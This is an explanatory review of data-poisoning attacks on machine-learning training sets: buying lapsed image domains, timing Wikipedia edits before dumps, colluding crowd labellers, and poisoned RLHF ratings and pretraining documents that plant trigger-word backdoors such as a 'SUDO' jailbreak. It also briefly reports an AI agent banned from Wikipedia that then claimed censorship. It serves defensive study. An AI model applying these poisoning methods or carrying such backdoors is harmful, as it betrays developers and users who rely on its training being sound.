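The buyer of a lapsed domain cannot change the captions, and so has less freedom than the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's paper. The target dataset is also over a hundred times as large as Conceptual Captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether poisoning still works under these conditions, using their own copy of LAION-400M, which put nobody else at risk.

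They picked ten classes, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap, buyable domains. For each class they took 1,000 of those rows and replaced all their images with a single unrelated picture. The domains for all ten classes together would have cost at most $1,000. A poison count of 1,000 is 0.00025% of the dataset, or one image in 400,000. (An appendix gives the rate as 0.000025%, which is a slip.)

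In a second test, the researchers tried to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The filter, which comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, compares a picture's embedding with those of a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts, and blocks the picture if any of them is too similar. The researchers picked ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe.

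They then trained one model on the dataset with all of these changes. It assigned the chosen picture to the attacker's class in 60% of cases, and the filter wrongly blocked a chosen picture in 90% of cases. (The main text says "above 90%", the appendix 90%.)

Each percentage comes from ten pictures and one trained model, so six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The test shows that an attacker who can't write captions can still find enough suitable ones to mislead a model trained on hundreds of millions of images. The researchers tried only 1,000 images per target, so the test doesn't establish how few would be enough.

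They also did not test a backdoor. If a backdoor in LAION-400M required poisoning 0.01% of the images, as in Conceptual Captions, the attacker would have to control about 41,000 images. Domains costing $60 in total would provide that many, but the captions would not necessarily be about the right subject.

The attacker in this simulation fits the gray-box definition well, because the published list contains everything the attacker needs to know and the choice of poison doesn't depend on the architecture or training settings. But the attacker can't control who downloads the images or what they train, and the safety filter would fail only if its developer built it on a model trained on the poisoned data.

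### Checking each image against a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and with a secure function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the list includes the hash H(xᵢ) of each original image, a developer can compute H(x′ᵢ) for the downloaded file and discard the file if the two hashes differ. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the compilers computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain.

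Rejecting images that don't match their original hash makes the dataset much smaller, because websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures for harmless reasons. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who required a match would have discarded 1.8 million available images (62%) to guard against an attack that nobody had yet seen.

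Perceptual hashes give similar-looking pictures the same or nearly the same string, so a resized photograph still passes the check. An attacker can exploit that tolerance by searching for small changes that give the poison image the perceptual hash of the picture it replaces, much as in feature collision. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues still counted it as vulnerable.

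Reviewers at a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Three more large datasets were released without hashes even after the first version of the paper was public. The reviewers were right that the remedy is old, but the attack still works when dataset developers don't use it.

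### Who checks hashes now

Hashes in a dataset's list help only if the download software checks the downloaded files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the face datasets, already included hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes.

After the researchers contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes to six lists: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". CommonPool, introduced in *DataComp* (2023), also includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, which the paper describes as a safeguard against poisoning.

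LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after an outside researcher found links to child abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION says it computed hashes of the images in early 2023, in response to the poisoning study, and that checking images against these hashes keeps unknown pictures out. However, the dataset's list of links comes from web crawls up to September 2022. If a domain changed hands between the crawl and early 2023, LAION would have hashed the new owner's picture, which would then pass the check as the original.

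Most people fetch the images with a free program called img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged. The researchers added an option to verify SHA-256 hashes. As of October 2026, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the program computes a hash of every downloaded image by default but compares it with the one in the list only if the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

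The lists are still in use. Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times by 2025, including half a million times in October 2024. The English part of LAION's cleaned list had 4,269 downloads in one month in mid-2026. These figures count downloads of the lists, which may not lead to full downloads of the images, so they aren't comparable with the 800 downloads counted earlier. They also don't measure how many users turned on the hash check.

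New lists continue to appear. LAION's *Open by default* page describes a video dataset with 1.3 billion addresses. These point to video platforms, whose domains are much less likely to lapse than those of small websites. An attacker would therefore probably gain little by buying expired domains from this list.

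## Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but other editors usually undo a malicious change within minutes. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a few minutes can be enough, because developers who train on Wikipedia don't normally copy the live site, which forbids crawlers from doing so. They use dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia published regularly by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the dump process will copy an article can edit the article just before. The researchers call this frontrunning poisoning.

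Reverting the edit repairs the live article but not a snapshot that already contains it. Everyone who trains on that snapshot gets the altered text, even if it was on the site for only ten minutes. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 Google language model, but it makes up only a small share of most later training sets.

The attacker needs an internet connection and some public information about the dumps, but no knowledge of the model.

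### Predicting when the dump reaches an article

At the time of the study, the English dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. The whole process took nearly a day, so an attacker could not tell from the start time alone when a particular article would be copied.

But Wikimedia published live statistics on each dump, including its starting time, and the programs worked at nearly the same pace every time. Write t₀ for the start of the coming dump and tᵢ for the moment it copies article i, and mark the same moments in the previous dump with a prime. Then

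tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (t′ᵢ − t′₀).

If the last dump reached an article nine hours after it started, the next one should too.

The dumps don't record t′ᵢ, but an outsider can work it out from Wikipedia's edit history, which gives the exact time of every edit. Suppose one program copied articles 499, 500 and 501 in that order. If the dump includes an edit made to article 499 at 14:00 but is missing an edit made to article 501 at 14:40, the program copied article 499 after 14:00 and article 501 before 14:40. It therefore copied article 500 between those times, even if nobody had edited that article for weeks.

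Carlini and colleagues computed such an interval for every article and fitted a straight line through the intervals of each program. On average, the fitted time was at most 27 minutes from the true one. Using the fit for the next dump added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases. They concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, on average.

### The estimate of 6.5%

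The attack also depends on how long a malicious edit lasts. The researchers searched the editors' comments on all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that signal a reversion, such as "revert" or "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour.

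An attempt can fail in two ways. If the attacker edits too late, the dump has already copied the article. If the attacker edits too early, somebody reverts the edit before the dump arrives. Let sᵢ be the time of the attacker's edit to article i, which is the predicted copying time plus an adjustment a that is the same for all articles. Let eᵢ and lᵢ be the earliest and latest times at which the dump could have copied the article, and let r(sᵢ, lᵢ) be the probability that an edit made at sᵢ is gone by lᵢ. With N articles, the share of edits that end up in the dump is at least

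A(a) = (1/N) × the sum over all i of [sᵢ ≤ eᵢ] × (1 − r(sᵢ, lᵢ)),

where the square bracket equals 1 if the edit came in time and 0 if it didn't. The researchers tried many values of a, and the best gave 0.065, or 6.5%.

This figure is much lower than the 32% of reversions that take over an hour, because the formula assumes the worst case for the attacker whenever the timing is uncertain. If the dump copied an article at some point between 14:00 and 14:40, the formula counts an edit at 14:10 as too late, even though the article may not have been copied until 14:30. It counts an edit at 13:50 only if that edit would have survived until 14:40.

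The 6.5% figure is more useful as the probability that a well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. An attacker who wants 100 poisoned articles would have to edit about 1,540. Carlini and colleagues describe the figure as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison, but reaching that share would require a well-timed edit to every one of the millions of English articles. An edit made at a random moment would have a chance of roughly 0.7%, because the researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours and the dumps copied each article about once every 15 days.

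### Other languages

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset that developers often use to train multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one.

Smaller Wikipedias are more exposed mainly because their dumps are easier to predict. A short dump leaves less room for error, and a Wikipedia that changes little between dumps takes about the same time to copy each time. The estimates for larger Wikipedias, such as the Spanish and Italian, were close to the English figure. The lowest estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, are partly an effect of the method, because the interval between eᵢ and lᵢ is wide where people edit rarely, and the formula then gives a very low minimum. Multilingual datasets also tend to draw more of their text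 from Wikipedia than English ones do.

### How far to trust the figures

Nobody has tested the attack. Carlini and colleagues made no edits because they thought it wrong to vandalise an encyclopedia for research, so they inferred every input from public records. They also chose the best adjustment, a, after seeing the results for the same dumps. A real attacker would have to choose it in advance, though data from more dumps would help.

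A large attack would be harder than the formula implies. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit, and administrators ban disruptive accounts and IP addresses. They also ban accounts for automation alone. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* describes how editors spotted an AI agent called TomWikiAssist in March 2026 and blocked it indefinitely. The researchers themselves say that rates as high as 25% are unlikely ever to occur. These obstacles matter less to someone who wants to alter a few dozen articles rather than thousands.

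Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The formula allows one attempt per article, but an attacker could restore the edit each time someone removed it. When a reversion undid an edit older than the one just before it, the researchers' method underestimated how long the malicious edit had lasted. A search for reversions also misses malicious edits that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to end up in a snapshot.

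The measured lifetimes also depend heavily on what counts as a reversion. Carlini and colleagues found that about 90% of reversions on the English Wikipedia came within a day. In a notebook called *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026), a developer who works on Wikimedia's dumps, counted every edit that a later editor undid by restoring an earlier version of the page exactly. Only 55% of these edits were undone within 48 hours, and 13% lasted more than a year. This count covers all of Wikimedia's sites, including its dictionaries, and every kind of reversion, so it doesn't show that vandalism lasts longer than Carlini and colleagues thought.

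The study also does not show whether the poison would work, because Carlini and colleagues trained no model on altered Wikipedia text. They note that 6.5% is far above the poison rates that succeeded in earlier attacks, but those attacks targeted models trained on images and captions.

### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, and both make the attacker keep an edit alive for longer.

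One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell whether the dump will reach an article in the first hour or the last, and has to keep the edit in place throughout to be sure. If editors take a time Δ to remove a malicious edit and the dump takes a time D, the share of articles protected is

1 − Δ/D.

With Δ at 2.5 hours and D at 24 hours, that is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%.

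The remaining 10.5% can't be compared directly with the 6.5% estimated for the attack on the existing dumps, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a minimum for an attacker with imperfect timing. The 10.5% assumes that every malicious edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours. Under that assumption, an attacker with perfect timing could get an edit to any article into a dump that runs in a known order, so random order would cut the exposure from 100% to 10.5%.

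However, the assumption is too favourable to the defence. The researchers found that about 10% of reversions take more than a day. If the attacker made such an edit just before a 24-hour dump began, the dump would include it whatever the order. Those edits alone account for nearly all of the 10.5%, and some shorter-lived ones would also get through. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit.

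The other defence is to copy the articles, hold the snapshot back, and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as many in the snapshot. The reversions must come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text from the snapshot.

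A waiting period helps against the long-lived edits that defeat random snapshot order, but only if someone eventually notices them. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or a language with few moderators. Carlini and colleagues also mention edits that look acceptable to a human reader and affect only what a model learns, so editors might never remove them.

### The dumps since January 2026

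Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its dumps, apparently for other reasons. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The entry gives greater stability as the reason to prefer the new files and does not mention random order or a waiting period. The mid-month dump due on 20 January never started, which surprised users whose programs relied on it.

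The monthly schedule gives an attacker half as many chances, but a poisoned dump also remains the latest one for twice as long. Wikimedia has marked some of the old files as deprecated, but a developer says in the same entry that there is no plan to remove "pages-articles", which holds the current text of the articles. The decision does not change how the old process copies the articles, so anyone who still trains on that file is probably exposed in much the same way as in 2022.

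The new files come from a different process. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a design in which a continuous stream of page changes updates a set of tables, and a separate program writes the dump from those tables with a delay of at most two days. An attacker can't time an edit to these files by counting through article IDs. The attack may still not be harder, because the description doesn't specify which version of each article the program takes. If the program takes every article as it stood at one announced moment, the attacker no longer has to predict when an article will be copied. If it also includes reversions made during the delay, editors have a short time to undo a malicious edit before it reaches the dump.

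The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. Unlike the hashes in image lists, these don't stop the attack, because Wikimedia computes them after the malicious edit is in the file.

### Hourly files and live feeds

Many AI companies no longer depend on the monthly dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the foundation's commercial service, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. It offers hourly updated downloads of each language's Wikipedia, a real-time feed of changes, and the latest version of any article on request. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page, the downloads and individual articles are also available with a free account. The partner announcement doesn't specify which company uses which product, or whether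 the text is used for training or only to answer users' questions.

With hourly files, the attacker can no longer reach every developer by timing an edit to one snapshot. An edit that lasts ten minutes may get into one hour's file and be gone from the next, so it reaches only the developers who downloaded that file. To target a particular company, the attacker would have to know when it downloads its copy, which is much harder to find out than a public schedule. A company that subscribes to the live feed receives nearly every malicious edit, followed by its reversion. The edit does lasting harm only if the company freezes its training set between the two.

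Wikimedia knew of this risk before the study. A Wikimedia employee (RBrounley_WMF, 2020) wrote that large users of its data were accidentally taking in vandalism before editors caught it. Wikimedia Enterprise now attaches to each new version of an article an estimate of the probability that editors will revert it. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives an example in which the estimate is 74%, and a developer could skip that version and wait for the next. This resembles the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed, except that each developer has to set it up. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that such signals are not filters, so a developer who ignores them receives the doubtful edit with all the others.

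## Dishonest workers who label data or rate answers

A worker hired to label data can submit any label directly to the developer, while an attacker who edits Wikipedia or buys a lapsed domain has to wait for a developer to collect the result. Almost anyone can get this work through crowdsourcing platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the worker doesn't need to know anything about the model. The main obstacle is quality control, but most quality-control methods are designed to catch careless workers, not hostile ones.

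### Several workers for each item

The usual safeguard is redundant labelling, in which the developer gives each item to several workers and combines their answers, most simply by majority vote. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each vote is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The majority errs if at least three votes are wrong, which happens with probability

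10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

If all the workers are honest and right 90% of the time, q is 0.1 and the majority errs on about 0.9% of items.

Now let 20% of the workforce always vote wrong, and let the platform assign items at random. The chance that a single vote is wrong rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the majority errs on about 13.8% of items, sixteen times as many. The errors are spread unevenly:

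| Dishonest workers among the five | Share of items | Chance that the majority errs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.9% |
| One | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| Two | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 5.8% | 100% |

When two of the five workers on an item are dishonest, a mistake by one of the three honest workers is enough to give the wrong answer a majority. Items with two dishonest workers therefore account for nearly as many errors as items with three or more.

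### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a habitual liar the same weight as an expert. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, instead estimates each worker's reliability from the labels themselves. For worker k, let aₖ be the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes", and bₖ the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "no". Nobody knows these numbers or the true answers at the start, so the method alternates between two steps:

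1. Using the current estimates of reliability, compute the probability that the true answer to each item is "yes".
2. Using those probabilities, estimate again how often each worker is right.

It repeats the steps until the numbers settle, then labels an item "yes" if its probability is above one half.

If a worker is equally reliable on both kinds of item (aₖ = bₖ), each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by aₖ/(1 − aₖ). A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. A random guesser's vote multiplies them by 1, so it has no effect. Below 50% accuracy, the factor is less than 1, so the vote counts against the chosen answer. The workers in the example who always lie would therefore do little harm once the method has identified them, because their votes would count as evidence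 for the opposite answer. This works only if honest workers supply enough of the labels to determine which answers look right.

### Colluders who lie about a few items

The same weighting gives more influence to a dishonest worker who usually answers honestly. Suppose the method rates two colluders as 95% reliable, because they have answered almost everything correctly, and three honest workers as 80% reliable. If the colluders vote "no" and the honest workers vote "yes", the colluders' votes multiply the odds of "no" by 19 × 19 = 361. The honest votes multiply the odds of "yes" by only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the method chooses "no".

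Colluders can also defeat a plain majority vote by concentrating on a few items, provided that workers can choose what they label. Suppose 100 workers, 20 of them colluders, each label 50 of 1,000 items, so that every item gets five labels. If three colluders label each of 20 chosen items and vote wrong, all 20 final labels are wrong. Each colluder lies only three times and is still right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for an honest worker. About 28 of the 1,000 final labels are wrong, including the 20 the attacker chose, compared with 138 when the colluders lie about everything.

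Random assignment removes most of this power. If colluders can't arrange to work on the same items, and lie only about the 20 chosen ones, each of those 20 ends up wrong with the same 13.8% probability as before, so on average they would change fewer than three.

### How many labels the published attacks changed

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this kind of disguise into an optimisation problem. Their attacker chooses the dishonest workers' labels to maximise

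(number of final labels changed) + λ × (sum of the dishonest workers' estimated reliabilities),

where λ sets how much the disguise matters. The search alternates between running the Dawid-Skene method on all the labels and adjusting the dishonest ones. The resulting workers agree with everyone else where the answer is secure and lie where it is easiest to overturn.

The researchers added simulated attackers to records of real crowd work. In one task, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment, giving about eight labels per photograph. Two dishonest workers who each submitted 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, changed over 10% of the final labels, or about one for every two labels they submitted. When 27% of the workers were dishonest, nearly half of the final labels changed. Dishonest workers who guessed at random or always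 contradicted the consensus had little effect, as expected from the weighting.

The attack was far less effective on a set of 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, where it never changed more than about 2% of the results. The extra labels probably explain much of the difference, although the tweets may also have been easier to judge. Miao and colleagues count every changed label as a success, whether or not the original was correct, so the smile figures may overstate the number of new errors.

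The attacker in these tests knew the aggregation method and could see every honest label before voting. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), dropped the first assumption. Their attacker optimises against a substitute method, much as an image poisoner uses a surrogate model, and also chooses which items to label. They tried four substitutes against eight aggregation methods. The best were Dawid-Skene and a simplified version of it, which gave these average results with five dishonest workers, each labelling half of all the items:

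| Task | Honest labels per item | Dishonest share of workers | Dishonest share of labels | Correct results overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a dialogue | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Opinion of a company | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two descriptions match one product | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The results are less surprising given the fourth column, which is calculated from the dataset sizes. In the product task, fewer than 3% of the workers supplied nearly half of the labels. Each of them labelled over 4,000 items, about 30 times as many as the average honest worker, so a limit on how many items one person could label would have blocked most of the attack.

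Seeing other people's labels helps an attacker more than knowing the aggregation method. In another test by Chen and colleagues, the dishonest workers could see honest labels for only 30% of the items, and labelled only those. They overturned between 0.16% and 1.84% of the correct results. They also cast fewer votes than in the table, so the missing information may not explain the whole drop. An ordinary worker on a platform that keeps answers private sees nobody else's labels, and so is at an even greater disadvantage.

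### Numerical ratings and more robust averages

Some tasks ask for a number instead of a category. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied a dataset in which each of 700 texts had ten ratings of emotion, on a scale from −100 to 100. The aggregation method takes a weighted average and gives each worker the weight

log(total squared distance of all workers' ratings from the averages / that worker's own squared distance).

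Workers whose ratings stay close to the averages get more weight, so the attackers keep their ratings within the range of the honest ones. They give up on texts where they have little chance of changing the result.

When 10% of the workers were dishonest, the attack raised the average error on the targeted texts to 93.69. This error is a squared distance, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale. There were four dishonest workers, and each targeted text received one dishonest rating and ten honest ones. A single rating within the normal range can therefore move a carefully weighted average by about 5% of the scale. The attacker had full knowledge in this case, and the attack weakened as Fang and colleagues hid more of the honest ratings from the attacker.

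One proposed defence sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings end up in the outer groups, where they have little influence on the median. A second defence measures how much the results would change without each worker and removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error more than the first did, but it requires the developer to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are involved, which developers seldom know in practice.

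Both defences weaken as the number of dishonest workers grows. When 30% of the contributors to a set of temperature forecasts were dishonest, the median method still had a mean squared error of 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees.

None of these three studies trained a model on the altered labels, so they measure only how many false labels get through aggregation. The effect on a model would depend on which labels the attacker changed, because scattered errors do a classifier comparatively little harm, while consistent ones can teach it a rule. A labeller usually can't add a trigger to a picture, but colluding labellers could mislabel every picture that already contains an ordinary object, such as sunglasses, which in principle would create a dirty-label backdoor.

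### Test questions with known answers

Many developers also mix in test questions, often called gold questions, whose answers they already know. A worker who gets too many wrong loses the job. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), this is the most common form of quality control in paid crowd work.

Test questions catch workers who guess or always lie, but they are much less effective against colluders who lie about only a few items. In the earlier example, each colluder lies about three particular items. If none of these is a test question, the colluder scores as well on the test questions as an honest worker.

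Chen and colleagues measured this with ten test questions per dataset and two dishonest workers. The dishonest workers averaged 87% on the tweets, compared with 80% for honest workers, and 91% on the product descriptions, compared with 79%. They did worse on the other two tasks, scoring about 75% against 84%, but that is a difference of only about one question in ten. A pass mark strict enough to exclude them would also have excluded many honest workers.

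Colluders may even be able to identify the test questions by comparing the questions they receive and seeing which come up unusually often. The developer keeps the set of test questions small because experts have to write the correct answers and the developer pays workers for answers that add nothing to the dataset, so the same questions come up repeatedly. If 100 workers each answer five test questions drawn from a pool of 20, each test question appears 25 times on average, while an ordinary item with five labels appears five times.

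Checco and colleagues built a system that does this counting for a group of workers, and tested it with data from a real platform. They report that it still works despite various kinds of randomisation, and when a program generates many slightly different versions of the test questions. The crowd workers who used it spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. These workers wanted to keep their jobs, but a saboteur with the same information could answer the test questions correctly and lie on the others without being caught.

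A developer can make this harder by writing more test questions and using each one less often, though that costs more. Hiding test questions among the items an attacker is most likely to target also helps, if the developer can guess which those are.

### Screenshots for an ad blocker

Redundant labelling and test questions both depend on giving several people the same item, but some systems collect items that only one contributor has. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) describes one example, Sentinel, a project of the ad blocker Adblock Plus. Sentinel used a neural network to find advertisements in a picture of the page, because websites keep rewriting their code to avoid traditional ad blockers, which look for known patterns in it. To train the network, the project asked users to contribute screenshots of their own Facebook feeds.

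An advertiser could contribute screenshots that contain a trigger to a crowd-sourced ad blocker's training set, so that the trained network overlooks any advertisement with the same trigger. This is easy to do because anybody can contribute. The screenshots would probably also go undetected, because each person's feed is different and the developer has nothing to compare them with. Crowds also write the pattern lists of traditional ad blockers, but a volunteer can read a proposed rule and see what it does before accepting it, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a screenshot how it will affect a neural network.

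Adblock Plus labeled the advertisements for Sentinel with its existing pattern lists instead of relying on contributors. A dirty-label attack may still have been possible, because Facebook regularly changes its code so that such lists miss its advertisements, and a missed advertisement could enter the training set as ordinary content. Tramèr and colleagues describe this poisoning threat but do not test it, and most of their experiments concern evasion. Whether the network would have learned a trigger from such mislabeled advertisements is therefore unknown.

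### Ratings that train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers hire annotators to write prompts, read two answers to each from a language model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The annotators' choices affect the language model only through the reward model.

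Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack in which a dishonest annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word such as "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Unlike someone who labels ready-made pictures, this annotator can put the trigger into the data. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any of them when the trigger is present, even on subjects the annotator never wrote about.

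They simulated the attack on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the two answers in a random share of the comparisons. They used versions of the language model Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights.

Poisoning a small share of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without an attack, the model scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test comparisons. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut that figure to 44% when the trigger was present, and poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. Without the trigger, accuracy did not drop noticeably even at a poison rate of 10%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. The choice of trigger made little difference, and a single dollar sign also worked. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations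 did not make the attack much more effective.

The final language model needed about ten times as much. The backdoor survived both stages of training only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100. There are several reasons for the gap:

- The attacker can't write the language model's answers in the last stage or rate them. An attacker who can write training answers directly has an easier task.
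- The language model has to produce harmful answers to triggered prompts before the reward model can reward them. With little poison, few such prompts come up, so it has few chances to do so.
- A reward model with 44% accuracy prefers the harmful answer only slightly more often than the safe one, which is a weak signal to train on. More poison also makes it more confident in its wrong preferences.

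The attacker needed less poisoned data when the models trained on the dataset for longer, or when the goal was to get harmful answers on only one subject, such as murder.

A rate of 5% is high for an outsider but conceivable for a hired annotator. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and compared the answers. If all annotators did the same amount of work, one dishonest annotator in 20 would be enough. Rando and Tramèr mention a simple remedy that the dataset's makers had not tried, which is to have one person write the prompt and another compare the answers. Both people would then have to be dishonest to produce a poisoned comparison. With random pairing and a share s of dishonest annotators, only s² of the comparisons would be poisoned, so reaching 5% would take about 22% of the workforce. Honest annotators would also see many of the triggered prompts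 and mark the safe answer as better, which would further weaken the attack.

Searching for suspicious choices would be harder. Even the clean reward model disagreed with the annotators in about a quarter of the test comparisons, so a developer who discarded every disagreement would lose many honest ratings along with the poisoned ones.

### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbots often invite users to rate an answer or choose between two. If the developer trains on these votes, a user can write a prompt, including any trigger, and then vote on the result, much as the annotator could in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The attacker doesn't need to be hired, and the developer can't easily slip test questions into a private conversation. Redundant labelling is also difficult, because two users rarely ask the same question and get the same answers.

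The 5% threshold is a much bigger obstacle here. An attacker would need 50,000 poisoned votes in a training set of a million, and would have to cast more than that if the developer used only some of the votes it received. Attacks on a narrow subject might need fewer, especially if few other people ask about it. These estimates are extrapolated from an experiment with hired annotators and models that are small by current standards, so they are only a rough guide to the effort involved.

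Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and then the language model. A developer could instead train the reward model on users' votes but take the prompts for training the language model from a trusted source. The reward model might still be corrupted, but the language model would have no prompts containing the trigger from which to learn the harmful behaviour.

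## How many poisoned documents a language model needs to see

The attack on chatbot ratings needed about 5% of the comparisons, but it used a single dataset, so we can't tell whether the attacker needed that share or simply about 2,100 examples. These two requirements would be very different for web text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of web text, a stage called pretraining. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use 20 tokens for each of the model's weights, so a model with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of those tokens would have to supply 260 million, roughly the length of two thousand novels, and more for a larger model. An attacker who needed a fixed number of documents would not have to supply more as models grew.

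Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on the size of the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they put the same number of poisoned documents into the training data of models of very different sizes.

### Seventy-two models and a trigger for gibberish

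The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

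A poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. The attacker wants a model that writes normally until it meets the trigger and then produces gibberish. The measure was perplexity. If a model assigns the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n).

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point where the text became noticeably worse.

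With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in both, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's.

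### Why more clean text hardly dilutes the poison

Souly and colleagues describe two effects that could offset each other. Extra clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, so they may need fewer poisoned ones.

Their own results suggest that there was little dilution to offset. When they kept the model's size fixed and quadrupled the clean text, 250 documents still worked. They found the same with a second behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To test this, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published copy saved halfway through pretraining. They tried poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, almost regardless of the rate.

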